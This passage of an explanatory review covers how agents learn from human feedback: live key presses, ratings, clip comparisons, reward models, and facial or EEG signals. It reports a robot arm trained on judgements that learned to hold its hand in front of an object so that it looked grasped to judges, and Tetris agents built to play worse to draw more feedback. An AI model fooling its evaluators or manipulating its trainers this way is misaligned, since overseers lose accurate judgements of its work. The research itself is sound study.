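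For example, an agent might keep a number θ for each of three actions and choose each action with probability proportional to e^θ. If all three numbers are zero, each action has a probability of 33%. With α = 0.3, praise of +1 raises the chosen action's number by 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1, so the chosen action's probability rises to 40%.

A TAMER agent can respond to praise in the opposite way, because it predicts how much praise it will get. Suppose a trainer pressed "good" many times in quick succession when the agent stayed still, so it now predicts +5 for staying and +4 for moving forward. It stays, but the trainer now takes this for granted and presses "good" only once. With α = 0.3, the estimate for staying falls to 5 + 0.3 × (1 − 5) = 3.8, so the agent moves forward next time.

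MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many rapid rewards to train it to stay still in front of a pink ball, and then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove off. TAMER has this problem when praise gets weaker, but not when praise stops altogether, because it ignores silence. With COACH, any praise makes the action more likely.

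### What the convergence proof requires of a trainer

"Convergent" in COACH's name refers to a mathematical guarantee. If the feedback for each action equals, on average, that action's advantage under the agent's current policy, the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

Adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state makes no difference on average, so a trainer who is equally generous to every action can still satisfy the condition. A trainer who misses half of the agent's actions at random halves the average feedback, which only slows learning, as a smaller step size would. Trainers do more damage when they misjudge the differences between actions.

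Real trainers can meet the condition only roughly. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know its policy, and in practice must estimate it from the agent's actions. Prediction tests suggest that people are not very good at this, even when the agent's policy no longer changes. The trainer would also need to know how much future reward each action leads to and express it on a consistent scale. The dog experiment supports a weaker claim, that the sign of people's feedback can shift in the direction the advantage predicts.

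MacGlashan and colleagues had to adapt COACH to the TurtleBot, which chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave feedback of −1, +1 or +4 with a game controller. COACH applied each signal to the action six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds before, and part of it to the actions before that. For −1 and +1, this part was multiplied by 0.95 for each step back, leaving about a fifth after one second. For +4, the multiplier was 0.9999, so nearly the full amount reached actions a second earlier. The trainer could therefore use +1 to comment on a moment and +4 to reward a whole sequence.

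With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In one, the trainer taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally gave +4 for the whole approach. Afterwards, it went to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that the trainer built up from parts. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the strategies COACH is designed to support, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary people's feedback is close enough to the advantage to work as well.

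### Does worse behaviour bring the feedback back?

If trainers give less feedback because they are satisfied, an agent might regain their attention by playing badly. Knox and colleagues studied this with TAMER agents that learned Tetris from students' live feedback.

The researchers first varied what 57 students believed. Of these, 27 knew that they were teaching the agent, and 30 thought they were critiquing a recording, although the agent was learning from them too. The researchers' leading hypothesis was that teachers would give much less feedback once the agent played reasonably well. But the two groups gave feedback about equally often and trained similarly good agents. For both measures, a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no difference by more than four to one.

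This is only weak evidence against satisfaction, because the instructions told everyone to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move, which left little room to stop. In the next experiment, Knox and colleagues told participants to respond only if they felt it was necessary, and the feedback rate fell. The wording may affect how often people respond, which makes feedback rates hard to compare between studies.

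In that experiment, 19 students trained a normal agent that always chose the move it thought best. Another 30 trained an agent that deliberately chose worse moves when the student gave less feedback. If a student who had responded to every piece skipped one, the agent's measure of the feedback rate dropped from 100% to 20%. The remaining 30 students trained agents that also made deliberate mistakes, but in response to another student's feedback. This group made it possible to separate the effect of bad play in general from the effect of bad play as a reaction to the trainer.

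Neither kind of bad play significantly increased feedback, and both significantly reduced how well the agents learned (p = 0.024 or lower), even though the researchers switched off the deliberate mistakes for the final scoring. Knox and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to tell poor moves from worse ones instead of learning which good move was best. The students may also have become frustrated and given worse feedback.

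Knox and colleagues nevertheless conclude that misbehaviour can attract feedback, based on the subset of students whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines per game. In this subset, the 10 students whose agents reacted to them gave more feedback than the 16 with normal agents, though the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The selection itself could have produced this difference. An agent that makes mistakes on purpose is harder to train, so the students who succeeded with one may have been those who give a lot of feedback anyway.

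### Displays that keep people training

An agent can also give trainers a reason to continue without playing badly. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), Li, Whiteson and colleagues let 51 people train a live TAMER agent in Tetris over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. A control group of 16 saw only the game, another 16 also saw a bar graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and the other 19 saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty about its moves.

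The uncertainty measure depended only on whether the agent had received feedback in similar situations. The program found the three most similar earlier states with feedback and computed

U = 0.55 · d₁ + 0.30 · d₂ + 0.15 · d₃

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are their distances from the current state, nearest first. If the distances are 10, 20 and 30, the uncertainty is 16. Once the trainer gives feedback in the current state, the three distances become 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty falls to 6. It falls by the same amount whether the trainer presses "good" or "bad", and whether the judgement is right or wrong.

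Both displays kept people training for longer:

| Display | Training time, compared with control | Key presses, compared with control | Lines per game by the final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | 926.5 |
| Agent's uncertainty | +128% | +390% | 645.1 |
| Agent's past performance | +220% | +165% | 1,241.8 |

The increases in training time and key presses were significant, except for the increase in training time with the uncertainty display, which was borderline (p = 0.05). Everyone in the control group had stopped by step 2,800, while some people in the other groups continued for much longer. Fatigue from pressing keys does not easily explain this difference on its own. It may still matter, but how much fatigue people tolerate seems to depend on whether they can see a reason to continue.

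Li and colleagues conclude that only the performance display improved the agents, but neither group's final scores differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.27 for the performance display and p = 0.24 for the uncertainty display), so both differences could be chance. The clearest result is that the uncertainty display led to nearly five times as many key presses without any sign of better agents.

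Li and colleagues think people pressed keys just to make the uncertainty bar shrink. To see whether this could explain the low scores, they added random feedback to the control group's recorded training data, on some of the steps where trainers had given none. With feedback added to 25% of these steps, the retrained agents had about the same scores and average uncertainty as the uncertainty group's real agents. The simulation shows that such behaviour could have lowered the scores, but not that people behaved this way.

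In the museum experiment, every participant saw the agent's past performance. To add competition, the researchers also showed some participants the ranks and scores of the others in their group, usually family or friends training agents in the same room. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) report in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* that competition slightly increased feedback (p = 0.05, effect size r = 0.10). The 561 participants were between 6 and 72 years old, and 352 were children.

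Competition's effect on the agents' performance is less certain. In a direct comparison with the control group, competition made no significant difference (p = 0.30, r = 0.04). In the 2016 paper's combined analysis of all four experimental conditions, two with competition and two without, competition significantly improved learning (p = 0.035) and helped the best trainers most. With so many participants, even a small benefit can be statistically significant. Competition increased feedback mainly in the first 1,000 steps, so it did not prevent the later decline.

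### Scores instead of good or bad

A person with only two feedback keys can't show the difference between an advantage of +5 and one of +10. A scale makes this possible, but people may use it inconsistently. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested how consistent people are when the agent doesn't change. They recorded a partly trained robot arm trying to press a button, cut the recording into 100 three-second clips and showed participants the whole series twice without telling them it repeated. Of the 90 people recruited online, half marked each clip as good or bad and half scored it from 0 to 10.

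When people rated the same clips twice as good or bad, they gave the same answer for 76% of them. People who gave scores repeated the exact score for only 25% of clips, but came within 2 points for 78%. Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as binary feedback if small differences don't matter. Even with this generous tolerance, two random scores would agree only about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for two random binary answers. So the scores do not look less consistent, although real scores cluster and would agree by chance more often than random ones.

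Many participants also changed their general standard. Between the first and second showings, the distribution of feedback changed significantly for 15 of the 45 people who gave binary feedback and 27 of the 45 who gave scores. Average feedback went up more often than down, perhaps because people expected the robot to do well at such an easy task. Since the two showings were identical, the robot's policy can't have caused these changes. Changes in feedback during live training may therefore come partly from the trainer.

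Ji and Chen saw similar inconsistency in the ratings from the 50 GUIDE trainers, who often gave very different values to nearly identical behaviour at different moments. These differences are effectively noise for a learning algorithm that assumes a fixed standard. Some of them might reflect improvement in the agent, but Ji and Chen's examples came from within the same trajectory, where the agent's policy had probably changed little.

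Yu and colleagues then tried to make the scores more useful with a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics). It sorts a person's first 20 scores into a positive group for those above average and a negative group for the rest. It then adds each later score to whichever group keeps the two furthest apart, and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one group than to those in between. A score of 6 can therefore count as positive from a strict rater and negative from a generous one.

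The researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each participant's recorded feedback and tested it ten times on the real robot, where total rewards could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on filtered scores earned on average 4.2 points more than agents trained on binary feedback and 5.1 more than agents trained on unfiltered scores. So the scores contained useful information, but a standard TAMER agent could not use it without filtering. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that both too few and too many rating levels could impair learning.

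People may also disagree about what deserves partial credit. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a scripted robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to find the only three cards out of 12 that were either all alike or all different in each of four features, such as colour and shape. After a wrong attempt, nine people gave credit only for the number of correct cards it had picked, seven only for the number of features that followed the rule, and 20 for both.

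The researchers fitted a formula to each person's scores, used it to score millions of simulated attempts, and trained a neural network on the results. The network solved between 3.2% and 100% of new puzzles, depending on whose formula they used. Scores from people who knew more about machine learning did not lead to significantly better formulas.

These formulas include only the robot's current attempt, not its earlier ones, yet on average they accounted for 84% of the variation in a person's scores. This leaves little variation that could come from comparing the robot with its usual behaviour, although part of the good fit comes from the correct attempts, which nearly always got a 10. The participants also knew that the robot would not learn from them during the session, so they had less reason to reward improvement than someone training a dog that had behaved badly until then.

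## What happens when people judge recorded clips instead of the live agent?

A person who trains a live agent has to keep up with it, and nobody can do that for the thousands of hours of practice an agent may need. Researchers can instead show people short recordings and ask which of two is better, or how good one is. A reward model fitted to these judgements then predicts how much reward each step deserves. The agent trains on the predicted reward, so it can keep practising while nobody is watching.

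When people judge recorded clips, each judgement belongs to a known clip, so there is no need to guess which action a late key press refers to. But an agent with a reward model usually maximizes total reward over time, so an error in the model can create a positive reward cycle, a loop the agent can repeat to keep collecting reward. TAMER avoids this danger because its agent doesn't look ahead to future reward.

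### From a choice to a reward

Most researchers use the same formula to connect comparisons with rewards. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in two clips, the model expects the person to choose the first with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

Suppose each clip has three steps. The predicted rewards are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 in the first clip and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 in the second, so the totals are 1.5 and 0.5. The person then chooses the first clip with probability 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 73%.

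If the person chooses the second clip, the program adjusts the rewards to make that choice more likely. It does this by reducing a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice, or −ln 0.27 = 1.31. If the model keeps a separate reward for each step and the step size α is 0.3, each reward in the first clip falls by 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.22 and each reward in the second rises by 0.22. The totals become 0.84 and 1.16, and the probability of choosing the first clip drops to 42%.

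All three steps in the first clip lose the same amount, though the person may have objected to only one of them. The model can learn which one only from other comparisons, where these steps appear in clips with different steps.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this formula to train agents on much harder tasks than earlier researchers had managed with human feedback. While an agent practised, the program sent a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour and used the answers to update three reward models. It chose the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. The formula allowed for a 10% chance that the person answered at random, since people make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

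The judges were mostly contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They compared clips of 1 to 2 seconds and took 3 to 5 seconds to answer, so each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. With 700 comparisons per task, agents in eight simulated robot tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the environment reward. In seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, results were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than the same algorithm trained on the game score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars.

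In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to backflip repeatedly and land upright. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, and nobody had to define a backflip or perform one. The researchers supplied the judgements for the backflip themselves, as they did for two of the eight standard robot tasks, and they ran each human experiment only once. The results show that a few hours of judgements can be enough, but they don't show how much the outcome depends on who gives the judgements.

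Christiano and colleagues also used simulated judgements to test which parts of the design mattered. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the agent could develop strange habits. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had not been trained on judgements of the agent's later play. So even with recordings, people need to keep judging new clips as the agent changes.

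People can judge only what the recording shows. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a simulated robot trained to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a grasp although the hand held nothing. More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have corrected this, because every judge would have made the same mistake. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

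### Reward collected or decisions made?

The standard formula assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another might show a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any points, but most people would probably prefer its driving.

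Knox and colleagues measure the quality of decisions by regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. For a single step, it is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where the asterisk means that the agent follows the best policy from then on. This is the advantage with its sign reversed, but relative to the best policy, whereas COACH uses the agent's current one. If chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a whole clip is

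regret = V\*(start) − (reward in the clip + V\*(end))

and the preference formula uses −regret in place of the total reward.

In their delivery game, a van loses 1 point for an ordinary move, breaks even on a tile with a coin, and gets 50 points for reaching its destination. The coins stay where they are. Suppose the van starts six moves from the destination, so the most it can still earn is 50 − 5 = 45. In one clip it drives three tiles towards the destination, and in the other it drives three tiles away and crosses a coin on the second:

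| Clip | Reward in the clip | Most it can still earn at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −3 | 48 | 0 |
| Away, across a coin | −2 | 43 | 4 |

The standard formula predicts that 73% of people will choose the detour. The regret formula predicts that 98% will choose the direct route.

To see which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers the game and its point values, let them drive the van, and then had them compare pairs of short paths. No agent was learning during the session. Regret fit the 1,812 answers from 50 people better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for collected reward and 0.69 for a coin flip. The two models gave people's answers a typical probability of about 57% and 54%, so neither predicted them well. Some of this error is unavoidable because people could answer "same", and neither model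 can do better than a coin flip on those answers.

A more direct test used pairs of clips with the same difference in collected reward. People's choices still depended on how much the van's prospects had changed from the start to the end of the path (correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). So people care about where the agent ends up as well as the reward it collects on the way.

The choice of formula also affects what an agent learns. Suppose a program adds 2 to the reward for every step. The totals for two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so the standard formula still predicts the same choices. But each move now gains 1 instead of losing 1, so the van gets the most reward by never arriving, like the virtual dog that never went home. Comparisons of equally long clips can rule this out if people judge by regret, which counts driving around forever as a mistake, but not if they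 judge by collected reward. Christiano and colleagues didn't face this problem because they had removed early endings from their tasks so that an ending would not give away the goal.

Both formulas led to nearly optimal driving with the complete set of human answers, but the regret formula succeeded more often with smaller sets. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data specifically to help the standard formula, and without those data it produced worse driving than random moves.

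*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people judge by regret but the program assumes they are judging by reward. The program then learns something like the advantage under the best policy, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others. An agent could use these values well by taking the highest-rated action at each step without looking ahead, as a TAMER agent does. An agent that adds the values up over time is at more risk, because if the estimates are slightly too high, every good step has a small positive value and a longer route gets a higher total.

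### Teaching people to judge as the model assumes

Instead of changing the formula to suit people, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to follow a given formula. They used the delivery game again and fitted the reward models after the sessions. One group of participants saw the collected reward or the regret of each path on the screen. This requires knowing the true reward, which is what the method is meant to find out, so it only tests whether people can be swayed. Other groups learned to calculate one of the two quantities, or just answered a differently worded question:

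| Change | People per group | Answers closer to collected reward? | Answers closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39–43 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in one game, judging in another | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no |
| New question | 9 | yes (p < 0.05) | slightly, not significant |

The new questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for collected reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"

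The p-values overstate the certainty of the smaller experiments' results. Each person gave about 50 answers, and the tests compared individual answers, so a few unusual people in a group of nine or ten could produce a significant difference.

Training for regret may have failed to carry over to the second game because it was tiring. People in that group reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method. The training also had less room to change people's answers, because untrained people already judged much as the regret formula predicts. In the second game, regret predicted untrained people's answers better than collected reward predicted the answers of people trained to add up reward.

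Getting people to follow a formula doesn't guarantee a better agent either. In the original game, people who had learned to judge by collected reward did judge that way, but the reward models fitted to their answers produced worse driving than those fitted to the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the standard formula, which doesn't distinguish between some quite different rewards.

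A last experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. In games without chance, regret equals the loss in prospects over the clip, so it can't separate good decisions from good prospects. With chance, the two can differ, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, which is a poor decision that leaves them better off. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group about decision-making and another which path they would "prefer to start with", which was meant to draw attention to prospects. Neither question significantly moved answers in the intended direction, and the second significantly moved them towards regret (p < 0.05). With ten people per group, this leaves open whether people judge by decisions or prospects when luck is involved.

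### Writing a reward to match someone's choices

Clip comparisons can also help a person who writes the reward by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 people who work with reinforcement learning to set the eight weights in Lunar Lander's reward, such as the penalty for crashing or for firing an engine. The resulting reward had to agree with the choices of one of the researchers, who acted as the expert and had compared 148 pairs of recorded landings. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and the expert's choices.

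All participants could see the total reward that their current weights gave to each clip. Six of them also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a single score for how well these totals agreed with the expert's choices. If there are no ties, it is

(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

so a reward that agrees with the expert on 12 of the 15 pairs scores (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. A perfect match scores 1 and complete disagreement −1.

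No agent learned during the session. The researchers later trained agents on each participant's final reward function and counted how often they touched down on the pad with at least one leg. They did so 63% of the time on average for participants who had seen the coefficient and 20% for the other five (p = 0.042, one-sided). Participants who had seen the coefficient also reported about 30% less workload on the NASA-TLX (p = 0.02), though they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

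The landing result depends on very few people. In the group of five, the mean and the standard error were both 0.20, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, its average would have doubled. The experiment also does not show whether the coefficient helps people express their own wishes, because everyone worked from someone else's choices.

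Muslimani and colleagues then had a program set the weights from all 148 comparisons. Agents landed on the pad in 50% of attempts with the standard loss and 70% with a loss derived from the coefficient. The second loss limits the influence of comparisons that the model gets badly wrong. The difference was not significant (p = 0.29). Agents trained on Lunar Lander's own reward always landed on the pad.

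### Rating one clip at a time

People who only choose the better of two clips can't report that both are bad. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, instead had eight people rate clips one at a time, from one or both of two simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to move its tip to a target and keep it there. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. The researchers had trained an agent in each task and drew the clips at random from all of its training, so early failures appeared alongside better attempts. The clips lasted 50 steps in Reacher and up to 200 in Hopper, because 50 had been too few to judge the hopper's movement.

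Participants chose their own rating scales and could extend them if they saw something worse than anything before. They ended up with 4 to 12 levels. Because the scales differ, the program uses only the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each level, ranks the clips by predicted total reward and compares the ranks with the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. The model can therefore give different totals to clips with the same rating, whereas *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* pushes those totals towards a common value.

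The researchers used 100 ratings per person and task, and trained new agents on the resulting rewards:

| Task | People | Environment reward, new method | Environment reward, older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper | 6 | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences were significant (p < 0.006). But the Reacher agents still did worse than the clips people had rated, which scored −13.3 on average. Part of the reason may be that the instructions asked people to favour slow, controlled movements, so they were not judging purely by the environment reward. The instructions also described better and worse behaviours in each task, in order. The experiment therefore tested whether people's ratings could convey a standard they had just read, more than whether the ratings could reveal their own preferences.

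Participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Since nobody in the study compared pairs of clips, this doesn't show that rating is easier than comparing. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently.

### Real and simulated judges

Much of the research on learning from clips involves no human judges. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than the researchers. In most of their own experiments, a program generated the ratings from the environment reward. In the racing experiments by Muslimani and colleagues, the comparisons for fast driving likewise came from lap times.

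Simulated judges are useful for comparing algorithms under identical conditions, and they can produce results close to those from real judges. In the Atari games, human comparisons often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. In the ratings study, agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

A simulated judge follows whatever rule the researchers give it. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combined comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and signals to stop in gridworlds, CartPole, Lunar Lander and other tasks. All of the feedback was simulated, which the paper lists as a limitation. Combining all four types was best or nearly best in four of six tasks. In Lunar Lander, however, demonstrations alone scored 116, compared with 94 for all four types, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an agent trained on the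 true reward.

Baur and colleagues also tested the program when it had wrong assumptions about how noisy the simulated person's feedback was or how readily they stopped the agent. In two gridworlds, the combination kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stop signals differed from what the program assumed, but only 38% to 50% when the demonstrations did. In the comparisons, the simulated person still judged by collected reward, as the program assumed, so the tests do not cover the mismatch that Knox and colleagues found in real people.

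## Can an observer's brain activity or facial expression replace a button press?

All the feedback described so far takes effort, because the person has to press a key, give a rating or choose a clip. But people who watch an agent also frown, nod and notice mistakes without being asked. If an agent could learn from these reactions, a person could teach it just by watching, even if they can't speak or press keys.

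Researchers have mainly tried three signals. A camera can record facial expressions. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to detect the brain's electrical activity within a fraction of a second. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to measure blood flow in the front of the brain, which lags behind events by 5 to 7 seconds.

Each signal needs a decoder, a program that turns the recording into a judgement. Researchers train it on labelled recordings. If the label is the key the person pressed at that moment, the decoder learns to predict the person's judgement. If the label is a score for the agent's action, the decoder learns to predict how well the agent did, which matches the person's judgement only if the person agrees with the score.

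### Faces

In the museum experiment with Infinite Mario, Li and colleagues filmed the visitors while they trained their agents with two keys. The researchers told about half of them that their faces would train the agent too, with a happy expression counting as reward and a sad one as punishment. In fact, the agents learned only from the keys. Afterwards, the researchers trained a neural network to work out from two seconds of video which key the visitor had pressed. They tested it on visitors whose videos it had not seen:

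| What visitors were told to use | Without competition | With competition |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% correct | 73% correct |
| Keys and facial expressions | 70% correct | 78% correct |

Random guessing was right about half the time. The best result came from people who were posing for the camera and competing with their families, so 66% accuracy is a better guide to what can be read from an ordinary trainer's face. The task was also easier than reading a passive observer. Every video showed someone who had just decided to give feedback, so the network did not have to distinguish reactions to Mario from reactions to something else in the room.

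To test whether an agent could learn from such predictions, Li and colleagues replayed the recorded training sessions and replaced each key press with the network's prediction. In three of the four groups, the agents did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the fourth, where the predictions were 78% accurate, they scored about 10 points. Agents that learned from the real key presses, simplified to "good" or "bad", scored about 20. Both scores are low, since finishing a level is worth 100 points. The agents trained on predictions still benefited from the visitors' decisions about when to press a key.

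In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used neither key presses nor posed expressions. They told 17 participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research. The participants watched a taxi drive around an eight-by-eight grid, where it gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. To make the participants care, the researchers paid them according to the taxi's earnings and added or removed poker chips after each session. Rather than learning, the taxi switched at random between three policies, each of which pursued a different type of object.

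First, six of the researchers tried to read the faces themselves. They watched the recordings next to a version of the game with disguised objects, and ranked the three objects by how good they seemed for the taxi. They scored 0.21 on average, on a scale where 1 is the correct order, −1 is the reverse and guessing averages 0. The best researcher scored 0.57 and was the only one who did significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests. So the faces contained some information, but most of the researchers could not extract much of it.

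A neural network trained on the recordings also ranked the objects better than chance (p = 0.002) when tested on new episodes from the same 17 people. Smiles were common but did not reliably accompany either good or bad events, which contradicts the rule that Li and colleagues gave their visitors. Frowns and nods were more informative, and typically began about 1.5 seconds after the event.

Cui and colleagues then let the taxi learn live from ten new observers. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, these were unpaid friends of the researchers, watching from home. The taxi tracked the probability of each of the six possible rankings of the objects and drove according to the most likely one. In seven of the ten sessions, it ended with a ranking that put passengers first. Two of the six rankings do this, so guessing would succeed a third of the time and would have about a 2% chance of succeeding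 in seven or more sessions. This is the clearest evidence that an agent can learn from people who are not trying to teach it, but the taxi already knew how to drive to any object and only had to learn which type to pursue.

The same recordings were not enough to judge single actions. When Cui and colleagues trained the network to predict an action's value or advantage, it did no better than always predicting the average. They suspect this is because the face hardly changes from one step to the next, while the correct prediction may change completely. A TAMER trainer's key press has a similar timing problem, but it at least happens at a definite time.

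### Error signals in the brain

EEG is better suited to single actions. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce an error-related potential, a brief, involuntary change in voltage. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes a negative peak about 80 milliseconds after a person's own mistake in a choice task, followed by a larger positive wave between 200 and 500 milliseconds. A similar response occurs when another person or a robot makes the mistake.

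In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded EEG from five people as they silently watched an agent play three simple games. In Wobble, the agent moves a cursor left or right to a target. In Catch, it moves a cart under a falling egg, and in Maze, it looks for a path to a fixed goal on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent acted every 1.5 seconds, so the researchers could match each brain response to one action.

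The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the decoder separated right from wrong actions. The AUC is the probability that the decoder gives a randomly chosen wrong action a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. When they trained and tested the decoder on the same game, it scored 0.89 for Maze, 0.83 for Catch and 0.77 for Wobble. A decoder trained on Catch still scored 0.81 on Maze. Such transfer is useful because training a decoder requires knowing which actions are right, and anyone who already knows that for a new task has less need of a human teacher.

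To train agents on Maze, Xu and colleagues first recorded people's responses to 20 attempts generated by a search algorithm. From these they estimated which actions each person considered right, and turned the estimates into an extra reward, r_a, which they added to the environment reward, r_e. In episode e, the agent received

r_e + 3e^(−e/80) · r_a

where the first e in the second term is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The weight of the human signal falls from 3 at the start to about 1.1 after 80 episodes and 0.15 after 240, so decoding errors do little harm later on. Agents learned about 2.25 times as fast as without the extra reward. They needed about 500 responses per person, compared with about 2,070 when the agent used a response to every action during training.

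Probably no one watched all of the training in that comparison. At 1.5 seconds per action, 2,070 actions take more than 50 minutes, but each person spent less than 15 minutes on a game. The researchers apparently reused recorded responses. Their result shows that an agent can benefit from recorded error signals in a small maze, but not how people would respond to an agent that changes in response to their signals.

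Xu and colleagues also argue that error signals are more accurate than key presses. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to press one key for right moves in a maze and another for wrong ones. After the researchers excluded everyone who had marked fewer than half of the moves, the remaining workers correctly marked 53% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones at the slowest speed. In an analysis of Maze recordings from 12 people, the EEG decoder recognized 73% of the wrong moves and 70% of the right ones, so it was better only for wrong moves. The comparison is also imperfect because the key presses came from online workers and the EEG recordings from volunteers in a laboratory, and because moves that the workers left unmarked apparently counted as mistakes, whereas a decoder labels every move.

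In an easy task, a motivated person pressing a key can be much more accurate than a decoder. Only about 8.5% of the explicit feedback from the volunteers who trained Loftin and colleagues' virtual dog was wrong. If a decoder is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over three readings is right 78% of the time, and reaching 90% takes nine readings. A key press is then worth roughly nine brain responses. It may be worth more in practice, because the errors are not independent. In the maze, the decoder's accuracy depended more on the move than on the person, and the decoder detected a step in the wrong direction somewhat better than a failure to move. Repeated readings therefore don't help much when people's brains barely respond to a mistake.

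Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed 13 laboratory experiments in which people worked with robots. Decoders recognized error-related potentials with 54% to 87% accuracy. In most of these experiments, the researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials. A decoder that never reported an error would then be right 65% to 80% of the time, so accuracy in this range means little unless the researchers gave right and wrong actions equal weight.

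*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017) raises the separate concern that in most earlier studies the display showed observers which action was correct. Their brains may have been responding to a visible mismatch between that action and the agent's, and an agent in a new task can't rely on such a display.

Some agents have learned from error signals in real time. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) lists early work in which four people watched a cursor on a grid of 25 positions, and the agent learned which position each person had chosen as the target. In one experiment in the review by Achanccaray and colleagues, a robot arm used the decoded error signal as its reward to learn which action a person wanted for each hand gesture. As with the taxi, the agents mainly had to learn what the person wanted. The person with the robot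 arm was also not a passive observer.

The evidence for harder tasks is weaker than it looks. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated seven-jointed robot arm to carry an object past obstacles. A decoder used brain signals to estimate the probability p that an action was a mistake, and the agent received an extra reward of α · (0.5 − p). With α = 0.3, the arm succeeded in 37% of attempts, compared with 22% without the signal. With α = 0.5, it succeeded in only 14%. But nobody watched this arm, because the brain signals came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched other robot actions. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they matched those responses to what the simulated arm did. Without such a match, the extra reward would contain no information about the arm's actions, and any benefit would have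 another cause, such as chance or more varied exploration.

### Blood flow while watching and playing

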